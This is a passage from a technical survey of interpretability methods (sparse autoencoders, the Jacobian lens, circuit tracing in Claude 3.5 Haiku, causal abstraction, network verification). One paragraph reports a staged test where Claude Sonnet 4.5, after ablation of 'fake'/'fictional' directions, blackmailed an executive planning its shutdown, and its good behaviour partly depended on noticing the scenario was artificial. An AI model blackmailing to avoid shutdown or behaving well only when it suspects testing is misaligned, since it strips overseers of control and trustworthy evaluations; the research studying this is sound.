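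The exact shape is still in dispute. The 2024 work found that the circles represent time as continuous, so points between two days have a meaning. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) challenges this finding. Points can also appear to lie between two days because the surrounding text shifts the representations of all seven. To separate the two explanations, the paper takes thousands of excerpts that end in a weekday and swaps in each of the other days while keeping the preceding text fixed.

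A weaker hypothesis allows each feature to occupy a small subspace of several dimensions, with the activation vector still a sum of such parts. Weekday circles and the belief triangles of Mess3 both fit this version. Features of this kind are harder to find, because a search has to identify how many dimensions each one occupies as well as where it lies. The 2024 work found its circles by looking for groups of related directions in the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders, where each entry is a single direction.

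## Sparse autoencoders on production language models

Nobody can list the features of natural language in advance, so researchers try to learn them from a model's activations. Their main tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI trained dictionaries with millions of directions on the commercial models Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

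### How sparsity can undo superposition

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained theirs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into $F$ numbers, and the decoder uses them to rebuild the vector:

$$f_i(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{\text{enc}}_i\cdot x+b^{\text{enc}}_i\right),\qquad \hat x=b^{\text{dec}}+\sum_{i=1}^{F}f_i(x)\,W^{\text{dec}}_i.$$

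Each of the $F$ units is called a latent, and $W^{\text{dec}}_i$ is its direction in the dictionary. Researchers hope that each latent matches one feature of the model. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\|W^{\text{dec}}_i\|\right].$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total size of the latents' contributions, which pushes most of them to zero.

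The pentagon of five features in a plane shows why the penalty helps. If the dictionary already contains the five correct directions and only feature 1 is active, the activation is $W_1$. It also equals $1.618\,W_2+1.618\,W_5$, because $W_2$ and $W_5$ lie symmetrically on either side of $W_1$. Both versions reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the penalty is proportional to 1 for the first and 3.24 for the second, so training favours the correct one.

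This only works if few features are active at once. When features 1 and 3 are both active, their vectors add up to $0.618\,W_2$, and the sparsest reconstruction uses a single latent for feature 2, which is inactive. Such coincidences should be much rarer in a space with thousands of dimensions, but no theorem guarantees that training on a real model's activations will find the directions the model uses.

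The penalty also makes readings too low. If a latent has a direction of length 1 and its correct value is $a$, minimising $(a-f)^2+\lambda f$ gives a reading of $f=a-\lambda/2$. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by dropping the penalty. Its TopK encoder keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the rest to zero, so the autoencoder can be trained on reconstruction error alone.

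### The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

Many latents in a large dictionary stop activating during training. Both teams counted a latent as dead if it stayed inactive over 10 million tokens.

| Model | Latents | Dead |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.0 million | 2% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4.2 million | 35% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.6 million | 65% |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% |

In the Claude dictionaries, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. If 35% of the variance is unexplained, the error vector is typically about $\sqrt{0.35}\approx0.59$ times as long as the activation's deviation from its mean.

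Gao and colleagues measured how such errors affect a model's predictions. When they replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the dictionary's reconstruction, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

The same dictionary scored 98.2% on an older measure, which compares the increase in loss from using the reconstruction with the increase from setting the whole layer to zero. Zeroing the layer is so harmful that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. If zeroing added 10 to the loss, for example, a reconstruction scoring 98.2% would still add 0.18. The model would then give the correct next token about 16% less probability on geometric average.

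Many latents have a recognisable meaning. One in the smallest Claude dictionary responds to errors in code. It was active on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responded to division by zero. Templeton and colleagues then held this latent at chosen values while the model ran. A high value on correct code made the model output an invented error message. A strongly negative value on faulty code made it output the result the code would have given without the bug. The latent's description was based on the text that activated it, but it also correctly predicted the effects of these interventions. This is evidence that the model uses the latent's direction.

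### Error that persists as dictionaries grow

A larger dictionary reconstructs better, but the improvement seems to have a limit. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the error of their GPT-4 dictionaries, as a share of the variance, with $n$ latents of which $k$ are active:

$$L(n,k)=e^{-0.50+0.26\ln k-0.017\ln n-0.042\ln k\ln n}+e^{-1.32-0.085\ln k}.$$

The second term does not depend on $n$. With 128 active latents, the formula gives an error of 28% for a million latents and 23% for 16 million, and about 18% would remain with any size of dictionary. The 18% figure is extrapolated from a fitted curve, but the curve fits substantially better with the constant term than without it. Gao and colleagues suggest that the activations may contain some other kind of structure, or unstructured noise. They also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

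Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error left when a sparse autoencoder reconstructs an activation. They fitted a linear map from the original activation to the error vector. It predicted about half of the error vector, and a similar map predicted more than 90% of the variation in the error's size. Larger dictionaries mostly had high error on the same tokens as smaller ones. If the error came only from rare features that a small dictionary had no room for, a larger dictionary should have low error on more of those tokens.

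The part of the error that a linear map could not predict seemed to be different in kind from the rest. It contained fewer unlearned features, and new autoencoders trained on it did worse. It also harmed the model's predictions in proportion to its size. Choosing the latents by a slower search instead of a one-step encoder reduced it only slightly, which suggests that a weak encoder is not the main cause.

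The dictionaries miss some ordinary knowledge. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. They also found that the rarer a concept is in the data, the larger a dictionary has to be to contain a separate latent for it.

Many uses of a sparse autoencoder don't require a full reconstruction of the activations. Someone who wants to change how a model handles code errors needs one good latent for them, and can use it even if the dictionary has no latent for the London borough of Croydon. But an incomplete reconstruction can't show that something is absent from the activations, because the missing part could contain it.

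### Splitting and absorption

The number of latents for a topic depends on the size of the dictionary. The smallest Claude dictionary has one latent for San Francisco, the middle one has two, and the largest has eleven. None of these sizes is obviously right, and lower reconstruction error can't show which is, because a dictionary could reconstruct activations perfectly and still explain nothing. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent, by having a direction for every possible activation.

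Absorption is a more awkward problem because it makes a latent's description wrong on particular inputs. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied latents for the first letter of a word, where the correct answer is always known. One latent appeared to respond to words that start with S but did not activate on "short". A latent specific to "short" carried the information about its first letter instead.

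The training objective favours absorption. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions $s$ and $w$ of length 1, so the activation for "short" is $s+w$. Two separate latents would each take the value 1, for a total penalty of 2. A single latent with the direction $(s+w)/\sqrt2$ gives an equally good reconstruction with a penalty of only $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. TopK favours the same arrangement because it uses one of the $k$ places instead of two. Absorption can therefore occur whenever one feature implies another, even if training works perfectly.

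Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) changed the training objective in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained nested dictionaries together and required each smaller one to reconstruct the activation using only its own latents. A general latent in a small dictionary therefore has to fire on "short" even when a larger dictionary contains a specialised latent for it. This reduced absorption but somewhat increased reconstruction error.

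### Different seeds and untrained networks

The dictionary an autoencoder learns depends on its random initialization. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations, changing only the random seed, and matched their latents by how similar their directions were. For dictionaries of 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the latents were shared across seeds. This dependence on the seed appeared in three language models. TopK autoencoders, which reconstruct activations better, agreed less across seeds than those trained with the sparsity penalty.

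Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to break up a model's activations but should not be treated as a universal list of the features the model uses. Researchers could train several dictionaries and give more weight to the latents that recur. But a latent for deception that appears in one dictionary may be missing from the next only because the seed changed.

A dictionary can look meaningful even when the network has learned nothing. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights. They had a language model describe each latent from examples, then scored the latent by how well a language model could use the description to predict where it was active. The scores were similar for random and trained transformers.

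A likely reason is that text itself has structure. Even a random network gives the same word similar vectors in different places, and a description such as "responds to the word *bridge*" is easy to confirm. High scores of this kind therefore can't show that a latent reflects anything the network learned. This objection applies less to the interventions on Claude 3 Sonnet, since a random network has no sensible output to change. Comparing against a random network is an easy check to add to any such study.

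### Weak results against simple probes

If dictionaries capture a model's real features, they should help with practical tasks. The obvious alternative is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to detect one property, such as whether a sentence is positive. Gao and colleagues tested single latents on 61 classification tasks and found them much better than single coordinates of the residual stream. A probe, which can use all the coordinates at once, is a much stronger baseline.

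*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared classifiers built on sparse autoencoder latents with ordinary methods on 113 datasets. It tested conditions where latents might have an advantage, including scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. The latent-based classifiers sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods and choosing the best method for each dataset gave no consistent improvement.

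Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025). The team tested how well classifiers detected harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training data. A linear probe did almost perfectly, while classifiers using a few latents could fit the training distribution but did clearly worse on the new kinds of prompt. Training the dictionary on chat data closed about half the gap. The team then gave lower priority to fundamental work on sparse autoencoders.

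*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) replies that a dictionary can suggest properties that nobody thought to label, which a probe can then test. A probe alone needs labelled examples, so someone must already know what to look for. The reply is reasonable, but it gives up much of the original ambition for dictionaries, because other evidence has to show whether the hypotheses they suggest are correct.

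### Decomposing the weights

Activations depend on the data that someone runs through the model, which may be part of the problem. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, decompose the network's parameters $\theta$ instead:

$$\theta=\sum_{c}P_c.$$

Each component $P_c$ has the same shape as the full set of parameters. Training optimizes for simple components that add up to the original weights, with only a few used for any one input. On a toy model of superposition, the method recovered roughly one component for each feature.

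The full sum reproduces the network, so there is no equivalent of the missing 35%, but explaining a particular output with only a few components reintroduces error. The original method also required a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) partly addresses these problems. It splits each weight matrix into very simple matrices and randomly removes those that seem unnecessary for an input, to check that the output stays about the same. Both papers tested their methods on networks much smaller than a production model.

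### A small part of the activation that reaches the model's words

By 2026, the problems with the dictionaries that sparse autoencoders learn were well known. Barez and colleagues list dead and duplicated features, absorption, splitting and instability across seeds among the failure modes. Researchers still use sparse autoencoders, along with transcoders, which are related sparse networks that learn to predict an MLP's output from its input. But some of the most striking results on a production model now come from a method that doesn't learn a dictionary.

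Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ask which directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 make it more likely to output a given word, either immediately or later. For each layer $\ell$ they calculate

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t.$$

The matrix $J_\ell$ is a derivative averaged over positions and 1,000 prompts. It measures how a tiny change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ changes the last layer's vector at position $t'$. Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the unembedding matrix gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. This method is called the Jacobian lens, and the "J-space" is the set of activations that can be built from a few of these directions.

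About 25 J-space directions are active at a typical position in the middle layers, and together they explain at most 10% of the variance. Most sparse autoencoder latents lie outside the J-space, and these mainly represent syntax and other low-level information.

The part of a vector inside the J-space is small but has a large effect on what the model reports. In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to pick an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. They split the vector representing each item into a part inside the J-space, which held a median of 6–7% of the variance, and a part outside it. They then swapped the chosen item for another using only one of the parts, scaled to the same size. The new item reached the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials when they used the part inside the J-space and in 5% when they used the part outside it.

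Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that removing the most active J-space directions reduced the model's multi-step reasoning to almost nothing, but the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. In another test, the researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

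If 7% of the variance can account for most of the effect on an answer, a dictionary whose reconstruction explains 65% of the variance could still miss something important. The share of variance explained is therefore a poor measure of how much of the model's behaviour someone has understood.

The Jacobian lens can only name single-token concepts, so "prompt injection" appears as two unrelated entries. The researchers can't make sense of some readouts, and they can't predict which tasks will depend on the J-space. There are also more tokens than dimensions, so an activation has no unique decomposition into the lens's directions. Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as an approximate and incomplete picture, and they don't consider it sufficient for monitoring a model. Templeton and colleagues also call their set of features incomplete. Parameter decomposition aims to account for all the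 weights, but nobody has used it to produce a complete list of a production model's features.

### What a dictionary supports about untried inputs

Finding out which latents are active on a new prompt requires running the model at least as far as the layer the dictionary was trained on. The activation at that layer equals the reconstruction plus the error only because the error is defined as whatever the reconstruction leaves out.

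When a given latent is strongly active on new text, the text probably concerns a particular subject. Templeton and colleagues tested this for four latents with simple meanings, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Claude 3 Opus rated how well about 1,000 activations of each latent fitted its proposed description, and the strong ones all fitted well. If 1,000 randomly chosen strong activations contained no mismatch, we could be 95% confident that the mismatch rate on similar text was below about 0.3%. This bound assumes that the rater is reliable, and it would not cover a prompt designed to activate the latent for another reason.

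The reverse inference, from an inactive latent to the model not representing its subject, is much weaker. If the dictionary has no latent for the subject at all, that is weaker evidence still. Templeton and colleagues found it harder to measure how reliably a latent responds when its subject comes up, and the "starts with S" latent shows how failures to respond can go unnoticed. Gao and colleagues describe a simple text pattern that was right 97% of the time when it predicted that a latent would be active, but matched only 56% of the latent's activations, so it was a poor guide to everything the latent responds to.

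Interventions can expose behaviour that ordinary runs miss. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a staged scenario in which, as an email assistant, it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but in 13 of 180 after they removed J-space directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional". The good behaviour in the original runs depended partly on signs that the scenario was artificial, which is a reason to doubt that the rate would stay at zero with a more realistic prompt. The 7% rate comes from an altered model on six known prompts, so it is not an estimate of how often the original model would attempt blackmail on an untried prompt.

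A guarantee about new inputs would have to cover how later layers respond to both the latents and the reconstruction error. Neither dictionary comes with a bound on the error's effect, even for paraphrases of one prompt.

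## Tracing circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and whether a circuit explanation is unique

A dictionary can list some of what a model represents at one layer, but it doesn't show how the model gets from a question to an answer. In March 2025 Anthropic published a way to trace some of the steps in between. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method and evaluates it mostly on an 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight production model at the time.

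### A replacement model for one prompt

Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder captures a step of the calculation, because it predicts an MLP's output from its input. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the latents $a^\ell$ and the predicted MLP output $\hat y^\ell$ are

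$$a^{\ell}=\mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W^{\text{enc}}_{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\right),\qquad \hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'\le\ell}W^{\text{dec}}_{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

JumpReLU leaves numbers above a threshold unchanged and replaces the rest with zero.

Substituting the transcoder for every MLP gives a replacement model, which only approximates the original. To study a prompt, the researchers run the original model on it and record the attention patterns, the layer normalisation scaling factors, and the difference between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's prediction. They then build a version of the replacement model that holds these values fixed. The differences enter it as error nodes, which affect later layers but have no inputs and no interpretation.

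With these values fixed, JumpReLU is the only nonlinear step left. The input $h_t$ to latent $t$, before JumpReLU, is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes $s$:

$$h_t=\sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t}.$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the earlier node, and $w_{s\to t}$ combines the transcoder's weights with the fixed attention patterns. An attribution graph shows each contribution as an arrow, with paths running from the prompt's tokens to the possible next tokens. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program keeps only the parts with the most influence on the output. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by about 20%. Researchers then label the remaining latents and group similar ones by hand.

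Training the transcoder takes most of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that it takes about 3,800 hours on one H100 chip for Gemma 2 9B, an openly available model. Lindsey and colleagues report that, when the method works, an experienced reader can then usually make out the overall picture in a graph within one to two hours. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that lets anyone draw such graphs for popular open-weight models.

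### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could use a memorised link between the two cities or first identify the state as Texas. Lindsey and colleagues' graph contains both routes. Latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, and latents for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes naming a capital. The Texas and capital-naming groups together promote "Austin". Other arrows run directly from the Dallas latents to "Austin".

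The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by changing groups of latents in Haiku itself. They suppressed a group by setting it to a negative multiple of its usual value. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group, left the capital-naming group largely unchanged, and made Haiku name other state capitals. Suppressing the capital-naming group made Haiku give answers that were not capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas latents with the California latents from a matching prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

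The swap is good evidence that Haiku uses a representation of the state on this prompt, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce "Sacramento". Some of the other effects are less informative. Ameisen and colleagues point out that, with attention fixed, the direct effect of one latent on another is nearly guaranteed to match the graph, because both follow from the same linear weights. Only the indirect effects and the final output can contradict it. The researchers also often had to make unnaturally large changes, and they typically chose the range of layers where a change had the most effect, so the tests are better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size.

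### How much of the model a graph captures

With its error nodes, the replacement model by construction gives exactly the original's output on the prompt it was built for, so the match is no evidence that the two models work in the same way. A harder test is to run the replacement model without error nodes or fixed attention. For the 18-layer model, a transcoder with 10 million latents gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, which leaves out the easiest continuations.

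The 50% figure does not apply to Haiku. Haiku's largest transcoder had 30 million latents, with about 235 active on an average token. Its reconstruction error was 21.7%, compared with about 11.5% for the 18-layer model.

Two models can also produce the same output but compute it differently. To test for this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the activations of the 18-layer model and of its replacement, with error nodes included. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The discrepancies compounded with each layer, much like the error terms in the proofs of Gross and colleagues. Larger transcoders did not help, and they made the errors in the size of the effects worse.

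Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say this share is hard to quantify precisely, and it depends on their own judgement of what counts as satisfying. Their published case studies come from the successes, and even there they describe only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Many of the failures come from fixing the attention patterns. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but does not explain why the model attended to that word. In much smaller transformers, researchers already know that an attention head attends to the token that followed the previous "Aunt". Similarly, the graph for a multiple-choice question shows the model copying the letter B but not how it identified B as correct.

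Error nodes can also hide the whole mechanism. Haiku refused a request for malware when the request was written in scrambled letters, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so researchers could not trace what had prompted the refusal. A graph leaves out inactive latents too, even when their inactivity matters. For example, Haiku has latents for being unable to answer a question, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why Haiku invents an answer, researchers need to know why those latents were inactive.

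### Why a graph covers only one prompt

A new prompt changes which latents are active, where the model attends and what the error nodes contain, so it needs a new graph. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to approximating a curve near one point. The line $2x-1$ matches $x^2$ exactly at $x=1$ and closely nearby, but at $x=3$ it gives 5 instead of 9. An attribution graph gives no bound on how quickly its error grows as the prompt changes. Lindsey and colleagues call their examples "existence proofs" because the examples show that a mechanism operates in certain contexts. The researchers suspect that it also operates in others but cannot guarantee it.

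Evidence from groups of similar prompts is mixed. In about half of the rhyming couplets they examined, Lindsey and colleagues found latents for a possible rhyme word that were active before Haiku started the second line. In the rest, Haiku may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have had no latent for the planned word. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all twelve.

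An alternative is to look at the weights between latents, some of which do not depend on the prompt. If latent $s$ writes to the residual stream and latent $t$ reads from it later, the direct weight between them is

$$V_{st}=\Big(\sum_{\ell}W^{\text{dec}}_{s,\ell}\Big)\cdot W^{\text{enc}}_{t},$$

where the sum covers the layers from $s$ up to the one before $t$. Anyone with the transcoder can compute this without running the model. But millions of latents share the same residual stream, so many pairs have large weights between them even though they are never active together. To find the weights that matter, Ameisen and colleagues multiply each one by a measure of how strongly the two latents activate together on real text. This makes the connections easier to interpret, but it requires running the model on a sample, and it misses cases where one latent always prevents another from activating.

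Addition is easier because researchers can try every case. Ameisen and colleagues ran Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which it answered without error, and plotted where each latent was active. For 36 + 59, one group of latents represents the sum as near 92. Another represents the last digit as 5, because 6 + 9 ends in 5, and together the two groups produce 95.

A short argument shows why the model needs intermediate steps like these. With attention fixed, the input to a latent that reads the two numbers directly is one contribution from each number plus a constant, so

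$$h(1,4)+h(2,3)=h(1,3)+h(2,4).$$

If the latent is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both terms on the left exceed its threshold. At least one term on the right must then exceed it too, so the latent also responds to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Therefore, no latent can detect "the sum is 5" in a single step.

Haiku also uses some of these intermediate latents outside arithmetic problems. The one for numbers ending in 6 and 9 was active on a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where adding 36 to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with a latent for two numbers ending in 9, Haiku predicted 1998.

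Even for addition, the account does not always predict what happens when latents are suppressed. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the latents for the final 6 in 36 + 59, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. Suppressing those for the final 9 should then have given 92, as if it had added 6 to 6, but Haiku answered 91. The researchers had also mislabelled several latents when they relied only on examples from ordinary text. They found the mistakes from plots of all 10,000 sums, a check that is not possible for most topics.

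### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

The choice of transcoder also affects the graph. When the 18-layer model had to name Copenhagen's country, a graph made with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a path of seven steps, all through latents for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this path to latents in layer 1. Its graph is easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it may hide a chain of steps that the model uses.

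Counting the different explanations that fit one network requires an exhaustive search, which is possible only if the network is tiny. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then applied two standard strategies for explaining the network.

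The first strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues tested every possible circuit by removing all the other neurons and connections, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each circuit's neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the neurons' activations. They found an average of 535.8 ways per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

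The second strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. For example, a program can compute XOR as (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B), or as (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A). To test whether some neurons hold the value of A OR B, researchers use an interchange intervention. They run the network on A = 1 and B = 0, but replace the activations of those neurons with their values from a run on A = 0 and B = 0. If the network uses the first algorithm and these neurons hold A OR B, its answer should change from 1 to 0. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that give the predicted answer.

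Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms on their XOR network. 159 mappings from the algorithms' intermediate values to neurons had perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

Some of the 85 circuits must differ only slightly, using the same neurons with different connections, because six hidden neurons have only 64 possible subsets. The result for the two algorithms is harder to dismiss, because their intermediate steps are different.

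Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had only one interpreted circuit. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, although the effect levelled off after four gates. Language models have to fit far more tasks into their weights, which might allow fewer alternative explanations, but nobody can run this exhaustive search on a language model. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

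### When the map does the computation

The interchange test comes from a theory called causal abstraction. An algorithm is an abstraction of a network if changing the algorithm's variables has the same effect as making the corresponding changes in the network. Each variable may involve many neurons, so researchers first transform a layer's activations with a reversible function, called an alignment map, and look for the variables in the result. They usually require the map to be linear, although the theory also allows nonlinear maps.

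Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without this restriction almost any algorithm can match almost any network. They make fairly weak assumptions, roughly that different inputs lead to different activations and that every possible output can be produced by some activation.

A flexible map can create a match by computing the answer itself. Suppose a layer holds only the number $2A+B$, where $A$ and $B$ are the two inputs to XOR. This number is 0, 1, 2 or 3, depending on the inputs. The layer has not computed XOR, but a flexible map can label 1 and 2 "true" and 0 and 3 "false". The answer then appears to be in the layer, although the map computed it. A linear map followed by a cut-off cannot do this, because no single cut-off separates 1 and 2 from 0 and 3.

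Sutter and colleagues found the same problem in language models. In their task, a model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". With flexible maps, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. They could also match the algorithm to the smallest trained models in the openly available Pythia family, which cannot do the task either. A perfect score with an unrestricted map is therefore no evidence that a network has learned the algorithm. The automatic descriptions of autoencoder latents had a similar weakness.

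The complexity of the map may still be informative. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow for a given gain in accuracy.

### What could settle the choice

Requiring linear maps avoids this triviality result, but it assumes that the network represents the relevant variables linearly. This requirement also does not guarantee a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues matched variables directly to groups of neurons, without any alignment map, and still found 159 perfect matches for XOR.

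They suggest stricter tests that would require an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to justify leaving any part out. Choosing the simplest explanation would not be enough, because simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments. They also doubt that having one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

A more pragmatic reply is that an explanation only has to help people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues note that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. If two circuits are equivalent in this sense, there may be no need to choose between them.

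This reply is persuasive for XOR, because there are only four input patterns and every explanation gives the right output for all of them. But two explanations of a language model could agree on every prompt and intervention tried so far and still disagree on a new prompt. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues argue in *Position* that interpretability findings often fail to generalise and that researchers draw causal conclusions their evidence doesn't support. They want researchers to use causal inference theory to work out which data or assumptions a broader claim needs.

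This is less of a problem for proofs. A sound lower bound on accuracy holds whichever explanation led to it, so someone with several explanations can use the one that gives the tightest bound.

### Training a network to have small circuits

Developers can also train a network so that its circuits are easier to isolate. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI forced most of a network's weights to be zero, leaving each neuron with only a few connections. For each of a set of simple tasks, they then searched for a small part of the network that could still do the task when they replaced every other activation with its average.

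The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers with similar pretraining loss. One of them closes quoted text in Python with the matching quotation mark. An early neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes double from single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and the second neuron's signal to copy its type. The path is short enough for a person to check each connection.

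These networks take roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary transformers of similar ability. Setting more weights to zero makes the circuits simpler but the model less capable. Larger networks improve this trade-off, but the OpenAI team found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable.

The team also reported preliminary work on explaining an existing model by training a sparse network alongside it, with learned maps between the two networks' activations. This could avoid the need to build a capable model out of sparse weights, but researchers would again need to show that the substitute works the same way as the original.

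## Certifying a network for every input in a set

An attribution graph covers one prompt, whereas neural network verification covers a whole set of inputs at once. Given a network $\Phi$, a set of inputs $\mathcal X$ and a set of forbidden outputs $\mathcal S$, a program called a verifier tries to prove that

$$\forall x\in\mathcal X:\quad \Phi(x)\notin\mathcal S.$$

The verifier finds a proof, finds an input that violates the property, or stops without an answer. A proof establishes that the property holds for every input in the set, whereas Gross and colleagues bounded average accuracy, which allows for some mistakes.

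### Collision-avoidance networks

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and about 13,000 parameters. Its five inputs describe the motion of the aircraft and a nearby intruder, and its output is either "no conflict" or an instruction to turn. They proved, for example, that the networks always output "no conflict" if the intruder is far enough away, and never do so if it is close and on a collision course. Earlier specialised tools could only handle networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

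Reluplex searches for a counterexample. It writes the network as a system of equations and adds the conditions that the input lies in $\mathcal X$ and the output in $\mathcal S$. If the system has no solution, the property holds. The simplex method, a standard algorithm, can solve the system when every condition is linear. A ReLU is not linear, but it becomes linear once we know whether its input is positive or negative. Checking every combination of signs for 300 ReLUs would require solving $2^{300}$ problems, or about $2\times10^{90}$.

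Reluplex avoids most of these cases by temporarily letting a ReLU's output differ from the value its input implies. It fixes these mismatches one at a time and considers a ReLU's positive and negative cases separately only when it has to. Many of the ReLUs never needed to be split this way. The worst case still takes exponential time, because the problem is NP-complete.

### Bounding a network's outputs

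Interval propagation is much faster but less precise. It replaces every number in a forward pass with a range and calculates the next layer's ranges from those. Take a network with two neurons that computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x),\qquad -1\le x\le1.$$

Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so interval propagation puts the sum between 0 and 2. The true range is 0 to 1, because at least one neuron is always zero. The method tracks each neuron's range separately, so it allows for $x$ being 1 in one neuron and −1 in the other, even though both depend on the same $x$. The upper bound is still sound, but it is twice the true maximum.

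Linear relaxation keeps track of the dependence on $x$ by placing each neuron between two straight lines. If a ReLU's input $z$ lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, then

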